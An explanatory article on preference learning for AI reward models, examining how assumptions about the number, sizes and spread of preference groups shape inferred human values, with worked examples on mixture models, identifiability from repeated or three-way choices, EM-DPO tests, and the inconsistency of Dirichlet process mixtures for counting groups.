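# How Much Conclusions About Human Values Depend on Assumed Preference Groups

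## How are values inferred from choices, and where do assumptions about groups enter?

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices. In artificial intelligence, its main product is the reward model, a function that is fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses and scores how desirable each response is. Developers then train a language model to give responses that score highly. The standard reward model gives each response one score for everybody. A pluralistic reward model represents several sets of preferences, so it needs a description of how people differ. That description covers how many preference groups (sets of people who share the same or nearly the same reward function) exist, how large they are, how much they differ from each other, and how much members vary within each group. Analysts usually decide part of this description before they look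 at any choices.

The same set of choices can support different conclusions about human values, as studies of the Moral Machine show. This website asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered 39.61 million two-way choices from 233 countries and territories. Pooled worldwide, the choices gave a single set of priorities, the strongest of which were sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives and sparing the young. The researchers then compared the 492,921 visitors who had answered a survey by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found that none of these traits divided them into groups with opposite preferences. They also described each of 130 countries by nine numbers, merged similar countries step by step, and reported three "moral clusters". This method produces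 a tree of smaller groups within larger ones. The Western cluster contained a Scandinavian Protestant branch and an English-speaking one, so cutting the tree lower would have produced more clusters. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used choices from the same website and gave each respondent a separate set of moral weights, but treated all the respondents in their prediction test as members of one group.

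Suppose 1,000 people each say once which of two responses, a or b, they prefer, and 500 pick a. Everyone might be close to indifferent, or there might be two opposed blocs of equal size, or five small groups ranging from strong supporters of a to strong supporters of b. All three descriptions fit this result equally well.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how to rewrite each strength as the exponential of a score, which gives the form that developers use:

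P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) is the reward of response a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing a is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 if a's reward is 2.2 higher than b's, and falls to 0.1 if it is 2.2 lower. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

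Some versions multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter β, as Freedman (2026) does in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. A large β describes someone who almost always picks the higher-reward option, and a β of zero describes someone who picks at random. Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap, so someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly can look the same as someone with weak preferences who answers carefully.

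When people disagree, a single reward function has to reconcile their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual procedure treats the people who supply the choices as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. They also explain that, with unlimited data and unrestricted rewards, the procedure ranks each response by the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, and under it a response that everyone finds acceptable can outscore one that many people love and many others reject. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also observe that designers use this voting rule without intending to choose one.

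Researchers developed pluralistic models largely in response to this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, describe the aim as treating disagreement as part of what a model should capture instead of noise to average away. They note that real differences persist even among people of similar background. There is also a statistical reason to use these models. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved that if a population is a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has some prediction error that can't be removed, however flexible its reward function is. This minimum error grows as the groups' choice probabilities move further apart.

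Their remedy, like many others, is a mixture model, in which each person or answer comes from one of several components:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ π_k σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)), summed over k = 1, …, K

The model has K groups. Each group k has a share π_k and its own reward function r_k. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one. The model uses r_k to make a Bradley–Terry prediction for each group, then averages these predictions, weighted by the shares.

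What counts as a member of a group varies between models. Shen and colleagues give each recorded answer a hidden group label k and let the groups' shares change with the prompt, so one person's answers may fall into several groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each "human type" in a population a reward function and tries to infer a new person's function from a few choices.

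### Placing a stranger

The role of the assumed groups is clearest in that last task. Before a stranger has chosen anything, the model assigns a prior probability to each group the stranger might belong to. In a mixture, these priors are the shares π_k. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice under each group. Multiplying each group's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the updated probability of each group.

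Take the two opposed blocs, each with a share of 0.5, whose members pick a with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The stranger picks a. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If the same question comes up again, the model expects a with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The other two descriptions of the 1,000 voters give different answers:

| Assumed groups | Chance that each group picks a | Predicted share picking a | Chance that a person who picked a once picks it again |
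|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two, equal in size | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Five, equal in size | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The one-group model learns nothing from the stranger's choice, because it has no other kind of person for the stranger to be.

The blocs' shares of the population also matter. If the bloc that favours a makes up only a fifth of the population, the same choice raises the stranger's probability of belonging to it from 0.2 to 0.69, and the prediction for the next choice is 0.65. Such a population would pick a only 26% of the time, so the 500 votes would rule out those shares for the people who voted. They could not do so for a different population, and developers routinely deploy models to people who supplied no choices.

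The prior matters less as a person makes more choices. With equal blocs, a second choice of *a* raises the posterior from 0.9 to almost 0.99. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to place a new person on a set of shared reward functions. When each person has made only a few choices, information about the group can still improve predictions. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to eight judgments from each respondent and predicted the other five. Accuracy rose as the sample grew from 4 respondents to 128, whereas a version that treated respondents as unrelated did not improve. Estimates of one person's values therefore draw on data from others in the group, and the assumed grouping determines whose data is used.

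### Number, sizes and spread

Fixing the number of groups, K, amounts to choosing a prior, even if the developer doesn't call it one. Setting K = 4 puts all the prior probability on four groups, so no amount of data can change the answer to three or five. A single reward model is the case K = 1, in which everyone belongs to one group and has the same rewards. Developers often choose K for convenience, without believing it is the true number, but everything the model infers is still conditional on K being right.

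Researchers fix K, the number of groups, for different reasons. Shen and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer picks before training. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clusters of users as a compromise between one reward model for all, which fits badly, and one for each person, which is impractical. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fixes the number so that mistakes in discovering groups cannot affect its comparison of training procedures, although the groups in its data had soft boundaries and differed in style more than in meaning. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep the set of reward functions small partly for the ethical reason that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

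Other studies use the data to choose the number of groups, K. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a survey of which ethical principles people want in AI systems, chose four classes of respondent because four scored better than three or five on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It then computed each respondent's probability of belonging to each class, but those probabilities do not account for uncertainty about the number of classes. A fully Bayesian analysis includes that uncertainty by assigning prior probabilities to many values of K, but the analyst still has to choose those probabilities. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (Grün, Malsiner-Walli and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2021) compared four priors from the statistical literature whose means for K ranged from 2 to 15.5.

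Assumptions about group size are easier to overlook. Bayesian mixture models commonly draw each group's share from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A large value of its parameter favours groups of similar size, while a small value favours a few big groups with the rest almost empty. Non-Bayesian methods make similar assumptions. Grün and colleagues note that the popular k-means algorithm assumes clusters of similar size. Shen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the shares towards equality so that no one reward function dominates. This is a sensible safeguard in training, but it also builds in an assumption about how large minority groups are.

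Between-group spread is the distance between the groups' reward functions, and within-group spread is the variation among members of one group. The mixture formula above allows no within-group spread, because everybody in group k has exactly the rewards r_k. Any difference between two members' answers must be treated as noise or as a sign that they belong to different groups. Kim and colleagues instead draw each person's moral weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average, with a covariance matrix that records how widely members differ on each moral dimension and which of their values go together. A single group with wide internal spread can include people whom a model allowing less spread would divide into several groups.

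An analyst therefore cannot set the three assumptions one at a time. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes models in which the maximum number of groups and the prior on their shares jointly determine how many groups the analyst should expect to find. In a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows infinitely many groups, a single parameter determines that expectation. The number of components, which are the groups a model posits, can exceed the number of clusters, which are the components that contain at least one observed person. A model with ten components may put everyone in the sample into four. Grün and colleagues report that a data set usually holds little information about the number of groups in the wider population and rather more about the number in the sample.

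### Four conclusions that can come apart

A change of assumptions may affect the predicted choices, the number of groups, who belongs to which group, or the policy that someone adopts as a result, and some of these can change while others stay the same. In the example of two equal blocs, splitting the bloc that favours a into two identical halves, each with a share of 0.25, leaves every prediction from the mixture formula unchanged but raises the number of groups from two to three. If a developer then gives each group an equal vote, the influence of a's supporters rises from half to two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn of this effect when a system weights its components equally. Weighting by population share would avoid it. So would the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best, because an identical copy of a group cannot be worse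 off than the original.

Predictions are the most robust of the four in that example, but it matters whose choices the model predicts. Wu and Bodhwani describe a model that correctly predicts a 50–50 split overall but gets both groups wrong. One group picks the first option 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, while the model predicts the reverse.

Estimates of the number of groups have been less reliable. Grün and colleagues review decades of analyses of the same 82 galaxy speeds, in which some statisticians found overwhelming evidence for three groups and others found between seven and nine.

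Even when the number of groups is known, a person's membership can be uncertain. A new person who picks a once and b once is equally likely to belong to either group, so a method that must assign each person to one group will place them arbitrarily. A component that predicts choices well also need not match any community its supposed members would recognise. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether components reappear in new samples and carry over to new questions, and asking people whether the labels fit.

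The choice of policy can depend on how people are grouped, even without unusual vote weighting. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues imagine one response that is worth 2 to everybody and another that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. In a model with one group, both responses average 2, so they tie. In a model with two groups, combined with the maximin rule, the first response wins because it leaves nobody at 1. The choice between averaging and personalising also depends on what a split vote means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split may reflect noise, lasting disagreement, or people forced to choose when they had no preference, and each calls for a different action from the developer.

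## Can preference data tell one kind of disagreement from another?

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, the share of the population that picks a is identified, because a larger sample would measure it as precisely as anyone wanted. The reason for the even split is not identified, because all three descriptions would fit a million more votes equally well. An analyst can check whether a quantity is identified before collecting any data, by working out whether two populations that differ in that quantity would produce the same results.

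A prior normally matters less as data accumulate, but not for a quantity that the data do not identify. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of two descriptions are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. If both descriptions give every possible data set the same probability, that ratio is always 1, so an analyst who starts out thinking that polarisation is three times as likely as indifference will still think so after a billion answers. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), a book chapter on mixture models, explains that the posterior then spreads over all the parameter values that fit equally well, and that the prior can influence where among them the probability gathers. Data can still change such a belief indirectly. If only 26% of people pick a, for example, the data rule out universal indifference. But they do not change the relative odds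 of the descriptions that predict 26%.

### Opposed values can look like indifference

One question is a weak test, so it would be natural to hope that many different questions would separate polarisation from indifference. They do not if each person answers only one two-way question, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Their proof uses a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its relevance, informativeness and style. The weights, written β, differ from person to person. (This β is a list of weights, unlike the rationality parameter that has the same symbol.) For someone with weights β, let s be the reward of a minus the reward of b. Someone with the opposite weights, −β, has a gap of −s. If half the population has weights β and half has −β, then

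P(a preferred to b) = ½σ(s) + ½σ(−s) = ½

because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). Nothing here depends on which responses a and b are, so this population splits evenly on every comparison. So does a population whose weights are all zero, in which nobody cares about any of the features.

The cancellation also happens in populations that are not evenly divided. Subtracting ½ from the logistic function gives σ(s) − ½, which is an odd function (its value at −s is minus its value at s). In any comparison, a person with weights β therefore moves the expected vote away from 50% by exactly as much as a person with −β moves it back, so only the surplus of one kind over the other affects the vote. If f(β) is the share of people with weights β, the distribution splits into a symmetric part, ½[f(β) + f(−β)], and an antisymmetric part, ½[f(β) − f(−β)]. The symmetric part never moves the vote away from 50%, so the data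 can reveal at most the antisymmetric part. The same argument applies to any reward function and its negative, even without weights or features.

Suppose that 60% of people have weights β and 40% have −β. The 40% cancel out an equal number of the 60%, so every comparison comes out as it would if 20% had weights β and the other 80% were indifferent. A developer who uses the maximin rule needs to know which population is real, because two-fifths of people in the first want the opposite of what the rest want, while nobody in the second does.

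The average weights are the same in both populations, but the variance is six times as large in the divided one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the data do not record who gave which answer, no method that minimises an average loss, as most learning methods do, can consistently estimate the variance of people's reward gaps. It also proves that anonymous answers cannot establish which response has the higher average reward. For example, if 70% of people prefer a by 1 and 30% prefer b by 3, b has the higher average reward by 0.2, but 53% of answers favour a. The share would also be 53% if everyone preferred a by about 0.1.

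Further assumptions can remove some of this ambiguity. If rewards are linear in a feature, halving the difference in that feature between two responses halves everyone's reward gap. In the example, 49% would then pick a in the divided population and 51% in the uniform one, so a large enough sample would show which response is better on average. The variance would remain unidentified, because it depends on the symmetric part of the distribution.

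An analyst can also rule out mirror-image groups by assumption. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) reports a 1991 condition from Follmann and Lambert for groups that respond in the same way to some feature and differ only by a constant. In comparisons of two chatbots, for instance, everyone might value brevity equally while groups differ in how much they favour one of the chatbots. If the feature takes q different values, one answer per person can identify up to √(q + 2) − 1 groups, so two groups need seven values and five groups need 34. The assumption that everyone values brevity equally supplies information that the answers lack. Halpern and colleagues instead accept that infinitely many mixtures fit the same anonymous votes and aim only for pairwise calibration, which means that the model's split matches people's split on each pair.

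### What a second answer adds

Asking the same person twice can distinguish polarisation from indifference. Suppose half the population puts a weight of 2 on some feature, the other half puts −2 on it, and response a has one unit more of the feature than response b. People in the first half pick a with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and people in the second half pick it with probability 0.12. Someone from either half who is asked twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. An indifferent person does so with probability 0.50.

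The developer has to record that both answers came from one person. With such pairs, Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate the variance that anonymous data cannot determine. They take the share of people who pick a both times and subtract the square of the share who pick a on a single occasion, which gives the variance of people's choice probabilities. This is 0.395 − 0.25 = 0.145 in the polarised population and zero in the indifferent one. To convert it to a variance of rewards, they divide by the squared slope of the logistic curve, which treats the curve as a straight line. For the polarised population, this gives 2.3, whereas the true variance is 4. The method detects the disagreement but understates it when people feel strongly.

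These calculations assume that a person's two answers are independent given their values. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it. If indifferent people repeated their first answer 58% of the time and otherwise chose at random, their answers would also match 79% of the time, and they would look as polarised as the two opposed halves. Asking about a different pair of responses the second time reduces this problem, but the analyst then relies on a model of how the two questions are related.

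### How many answers does each person need to give?

Two answers per person can show that people differ, but they provide little information about the number of groups. In the earlier example, five equal groups have probabilities of picking option a that range from 0.9 to 0.1, and their members give matching answers 66% of the time. The rate is the same for two equal groups that pick a with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. A third answer does not distinguish the two populations, but a fourth does, because the share of people who give one answer three times and the other once is 41% with five groups and 45% with two.

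Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain the reason in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. If a person picks a with probability p, then a particular sequence of d answers containing w choices of a has probability p^w (1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so its average over the population depends only on the first d moments (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d). Any two populations that share these moments produce the same distribution of data. The five-group and two-group populations share their first three moments.

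If everyone answers the same two-way question N times, the data identify a mixture of K groups exactly when N is at least 2K − 1. *Mixtures of Experts Models* credits this classical result to Teicher in 1961, and *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits it to Teicher in 1963. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits Blischke in 1964 with proving that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

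Fewer answers cannot work because the data would supply fewer independent numbers than the model has unknowns. A person who gives N answers can pick option *a* anywhere from 0 to N times, which gives N + 1 possible outcomes. Their frequencies add up to one, so the data supply N independent numbers. A model with K groups has K choice probabilities and K − 1 free group shares, or 2K − 1 unknowns. Two groups therefore need at least three answers per person, and five groups need at least nine. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the two-group case to repeated judgments by a language model, adds that the data determine the groups only up to swapping their labels.

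The condition assumes that K is known. With three answers per person, an analyst who assumes two groups will get a unique estimate, but it may be wrong. If the population consists of the five groups above, then with unlimited data this analyst will estimate two groups with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, and won't be able to tell from the three answers that the model is wrong.

Collecting answers from more people cannot make up for having too few answers from each person. *Mixtures of Experts Models* simulated two groups that picked one option with probabilities 0.27 and 0.82, and compared two data sets of 500 answers each. With five answers from each of 100 people, the posterior was concentrated around the true probabilities. With two answers from each of 250 people, it spread along a curve of values that fit the data equally well, even though the analysis assumed the correct number of groups.

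*On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that answers to 2K − 1 different questions also suffice for K groups if the groups' answer distributions all differ on every question. Many preference data sets still have too few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to a prompt, had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, below the three required for two groups.

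A narrower goal can need fewer answers. Aiyer and Shao study how many repeated answers from each person are needed to rank models by average utility. They assume no groups, but they do assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the level of noise in people's choices is known, and that repeated answers are independent. The number of repeats depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility that must be ranked correctly. Estimating each person's utilities by a standard method and averaging them can require repeats in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the number. Better methods need repeats in proportion to log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds only a fixed number, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this in general. One of these methods uses a random number of answers from each person. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, though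 it needed many more from a few people.

### Asking a different kind of question

Developers can also ask people to choose among more responses at once. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) studied a model that economists have long used for choices among several products, in which each buyer has their own weights on the products' features. They proved that such choices identify the whole distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues extend this result to language models, where one choice per person is enough if each person chooses among at least three responses.

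A third option can help distinguish a polarised population from an indifferent one. Suppose that responses a, b and c have 1, 0 and −1 units of a feature, and that β is 2. People with weight 2 mostly pick a and people with weight −2 mostly pick c, so hardly anyone in a polarised population picks b, whereas indifferent people pick b a third of the time.

| Population | Share picking a over b | Chance of the same answer twice | Share picking b from a, b and c |
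|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% with β, 50% with −β | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 20% with β, 80% indifferent | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 60% with β, 40% with −β | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

The comparison works because the model places b between a and c. If people could dislike b for a reason the features leave out, a population in full agreement might avoid it too. The theorem therefore requires rewards to be linear in known features and people to choose by the logit rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The features must vary continuously around zero, although Fox and colleagues need only a small range. The distribution of weights must not have very heavy tails, a condition that most commonly used distributions meet. Finally, people's weights must be independent of the features of the responses they see. This holds if a developer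 assigns prompts at random, but it can easily fail if people write their own, since programmers, for example, will tend to see different responses from poets.

Ratings can supply information that pairwise choices lack. Some reward models give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation to represent disagreement directly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted pairwise choices unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response, recording whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality, are enough to identify both quantities. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. In their tests on existing preference data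 sets, however, other reward models and language-model judges supplied these labels, so the scale used to measure human disagreement came from models rather than people.

### A test on simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their three-option result with EM-DPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. EM-DPO starts with K copies of a language model, one for each assumed group, and alternates between two steps. First, it computes each person's posterior probability of belonging to each group, using the current group shares as the prior. Then it updates the shares and retrains every copy on all the choices, giving more weight to those made by people who probably belong to that copy's group.

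For the main test, the researchers simulated users with three personalities, each a list of weights on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. P1 had weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 had the same weights with the signs reversed, and P3 had (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). P1 and P2 each made up 30% of the population, and P3 made up 40%. Every simulated user chose once from two or three short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers then measured how accurately the best-suited copy predicted the choices of users with each personality.

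| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Separate models, true personalities known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Using choices among three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposed personalities, by 7 percentage points for P1 and 3 for P2. For P3, choices between two options gave slightly higher accuracy, and a single model for everyone was more accurate still. The single model's result would make sense if it learned mainly P3's preferences because P1 and P2 cancel out. In two-way choices, P1 and P2 together contribute a constant 30% to either response, so only P3's preferences shift the total.

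The improvement is modest, and even with three options EM-DPO stayed far below the accuracy possible when the personalities are known. Some of the gain may be unrelated to identification, because a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two. A simpler method that grouped users by the text of the phrases they chose also improved by about 1 to 2 points with three options. Chance may also explain some of the gain, since each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points if it rests on the 256 evaluation examples that the paper lists. The simulated users chose exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment cannot show whether real people's three-way choices would be as informative.

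The data came from three personalities, but the researchers chose four groups (K = 4) based on how strongly the trained copies favoured the preferred responses in a validation set. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed. They then trained a single model to limit the largest loss to any of the four inferred groups, compared with that group having its own model. This reduced the largest loss to 3.44, from 4.14 with ordinary DPO. However, the four groups this training was meant to protect could not match the three personalities one to one.

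In a second experiment, the researchers simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan by drawing answers from national poll results. Each user answered 32 questions, well above the seven required for four groups. Compared with a single model for all users, EM-DPO was more accurate for Britain and Pakistan, by 2.9 and 1.3 points, and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, by 1.7 and 0.7 points.

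## Can the number of preference groups be learned from data?

EM-DPO requires choosing the number of groups. Two kinds of Bayesian model avoid this choice. A Dirichlet process mixture allows infinitely many groups, and the number in use grows with the data. A mixture of finite mixtures treats the number of groups, K, as finite but unknown and gives each possible value a prior probability. Either model produces a posterior distribution over the number of groups, which appears to show how many kinds of people there are.

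Analysts can trust that answer only if the estimate is consistent, meaning that it settles on the true value as data grow without limit. Consistency is a stronger requirement than identification, because even when the number of groups is identified, the estimate from a particular model and prior may settle on the wrong number or never settle.

### Building a Dirichlet process mixture

Thomas Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process in 1973. It draws each new group's reward function from a base distribution, and its concentration parameter α, a positive number, controls how readily new groups appear.

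The process sorts people as if they took turns drawing balls from an urn that starts with only blank balls, of total weight α. Someone who draws a blank starts a new cluster, receives a random reward function from the base distribution, and puts the blank back along with a ball of weight 1 in a new colour. Someone who draws a coloured ball joins that colour's cluster, shares its reward function, and puts the ball back along with another of the same colour.

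After n people have joined clusters, the next person starts a new cluster with probability α/(n + α) and joins an existing cluster of size a with probability a/(n + α). Large clusters therefore tend to grow larger. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) describes α as a "prior number of observations", because the base distribution has as much weight as α people.

If α is 1 and nine people form clusters of six and three, the tenth person joins the larger cluster with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3, and starts a new one with probability 0.1. The person's choices then update these prior probabilities by Bayes' rule. If those choices have probability 0.01 under the larger cluster's rewards, 0.2 under the smaller cluster's, and 0.05 on average across the base distribution, multiplying by the priors gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.005. These rescale to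 0.08, 0.85 and 0.07, so the tenth person probably belongs to the smaller cluster.

Before we observe any choices, the expected number of clusters is the sum of each person's probability of starting a new one. That number grows roughly as α log n, where n is the number of people. When α is 1, it is 5.2 for 100 people, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000.

A second construction, known as stick-breaking, describes the whole population at once. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, writes it as

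w_k = v_k (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_(k−1))

where w_k is the share of group k and each v is a random fraction from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + α). The first group takes a fraction v_1 of a stick of length 1, the second takes a fraction v_2 of what remains, and so on for ever. With α at 1, the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Some of the stick always remains, so the model has infinitely many components whatever the data are, and computing a posterior for that number is pointless. Analysts instead infer the number of clusters in the sample, and often treat it as an estimate of the number of groups in the population.

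### Why one group can look like several

*A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) tests that habit in about the simplest case possible. Each person supplies one number, and all the numbers come from a single standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The model uses normal components with the correct variance and a standard normal prior on their means. Yet as the number of people grows, the posterior probability of one cluster, the true number, goes to zero.

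This is mostly due to the number of possible groupings. Under the urn scheme, the prior probability of any grouping is proportional to a factor of α for each cluster, times (a − 1)! for each cluster of size a. A grouping that puts one particular person in a separate cluster and keeps everyone else together therefore has α/(n − 1) times the prior probability of the grouping that keeps all n people together. With 1,001 people and α at 1, that ratio is 1/1,000. But any of the 1,001 people could be the one split off, so all these splits together have slightly more prior probability than the single cluster. Adding people makes each split less probable relative to the single cluster but also adds more splits, so their combined probability stays near α times that of the single cluster.

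The data do little to rule out these splits. Giving someone their own cluster multiplies the likelihood by about 0.71 if their number is 0 and by about 1.9 if it is 2, and the average over the population is 1. Miller and Harrison's first proof counts only half of the splits and assumes the worst case, 0.71, for each. Even so, it shows that when α is 1, the probability of one cluster cannot exceed about 0.74 in the limit of many people.

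That argument shows only that the probability does not reach 1. To prove that it goes to zero, they also count larger splits. Separate clusters of two people contribute about half as much in total as separate individuals do, clusters of three contribute a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the combined weight of two-cluster groupings eventually far exceeds that of one cluster. The proof uses Wassily Hoeffding's theorem that the average fit over all subsets of a given size converges to its expected value. The sum grows slowly, and its first hundred terms add up to only 5.2, which would still leave one cluster with a probability of about 0.16.

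A second paper, Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2013), extends the result to populations with any number of groups and to many kinds of data, including discrete data such as counts. This general result is weaker, showing only that the posterior probability of the true number of groups does not converge to 1. The paper traces the problem to the cluster sizes that the prior favours. If the process divides 1,000 people into two clusters, a split of 1 and 999 is about 500 times as probable as an even split.

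In the authors' view, the mistake is to use a model with infinitely many groups to count a finite number of them. They don't see this as a flaw in Dirichlet process mixtures, which estimate the overall distribution of data very well. If human preferences came in endlessly many kinds, a count that rises with the sample size would be correct. The inconsistency matters to someone who believes that there are, say, four kinds of people and wants to find those four from the data.

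Researchers do use the method that way. Miller and Harrison give the example of a study of 216 impalas, in which biologists wanted to know how many distinct populations the animals formed, and point out that officials may rely on such counts in conservation decisions.

### The extra clusters are small

Ascolani's theorem describes how the posterior behaves when the data come from K groups and the components have the right form. The model's first K components hold nearly all the population, and the combined share of the rest shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is on the order of 1% for 10,000 people and 0.1% for a million. For a fixed α, the number of clusters keeps growing in proportion to log n, much as it does under the prior.

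The data therefore determine the large features of the population, but the prior still controls anything that depends on shares smaller than about 1/√n. This includes the number of clusters, because a cluster of one person adds as much to the count as a cluster of 4,000. Adding or removing very small clusters barely changes predictions.

Miller and Harrison report that many researchers ignore tiny clusters and that this tends to reduce the overestimate, but they object that the resulting estimate no longer comes from the stated model. Ignoring tiny clusters is also risky with preference data, because a cluster of 20 people might be either an artefact of the prior or a real minority whose values differ from everyone else's, and researchers cannot tell which from its size alone.

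### Two ways to restore consistency

A mixture of finite mixtures puts a prior directly on K, the number of groups. Given K, it draws the groups' shares from a Dirichlet distribution and their reward functions from a base distribution. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that this model is consistent for K if its components have the right form and the mixture is identified.

The same counting argument shows why lone individuals do less harm here. Suppose K is 2 and the first group's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The number of people in that group is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so the probability that exactly one person is alone in a group is 2/(n + 1). For 1,000 people that is 0.2%. This probability shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whereas the corresponding weight in the Dirichlet process stays near α.

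Analysts can also keep the Dirichlet process and treat α as unknown. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, write the posterior odds of t + s clusters against t clusters as a product of two factors. The first depends on the data and the form of the components. The second is α^s if α is fixed, so it stays the same as the sample grows. With a prior on α, the second factor becomes the average of α^s given t clusters. If a large sample falls into few clusters, α is probably small, which makes further clusters less probable. This second factor then shrinks roughly as 1/(log n)^s, where n is the number of people in the sample.

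This can restore consistency, but only just, because logarithms grow slowly. Going from 1,000 people to a million only halves the factor for one extra cluster. The proof also holds only under narrow conditions. Each component must be positive on a bounded interval and zero elsewhere, as a uniform distribution is. The groups must be far enough apart that no observation could have come from two of them. The prior must make large values of α sufficiently improbable. Ascolani and colleagues expect the number of clusters to diverge if the form of the components is even slightly wrong.

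The remedy does not always work in other models. *Consistent Bayesian Spatial Domain Partitioning Using Predictive Spanning Tree Methods* (2025) studies a model that divides a map into regions and has a parameter that acts like α. A fixed prior on that parameter does not restore consistency. The parameter has to shrink as the sample grows instead.

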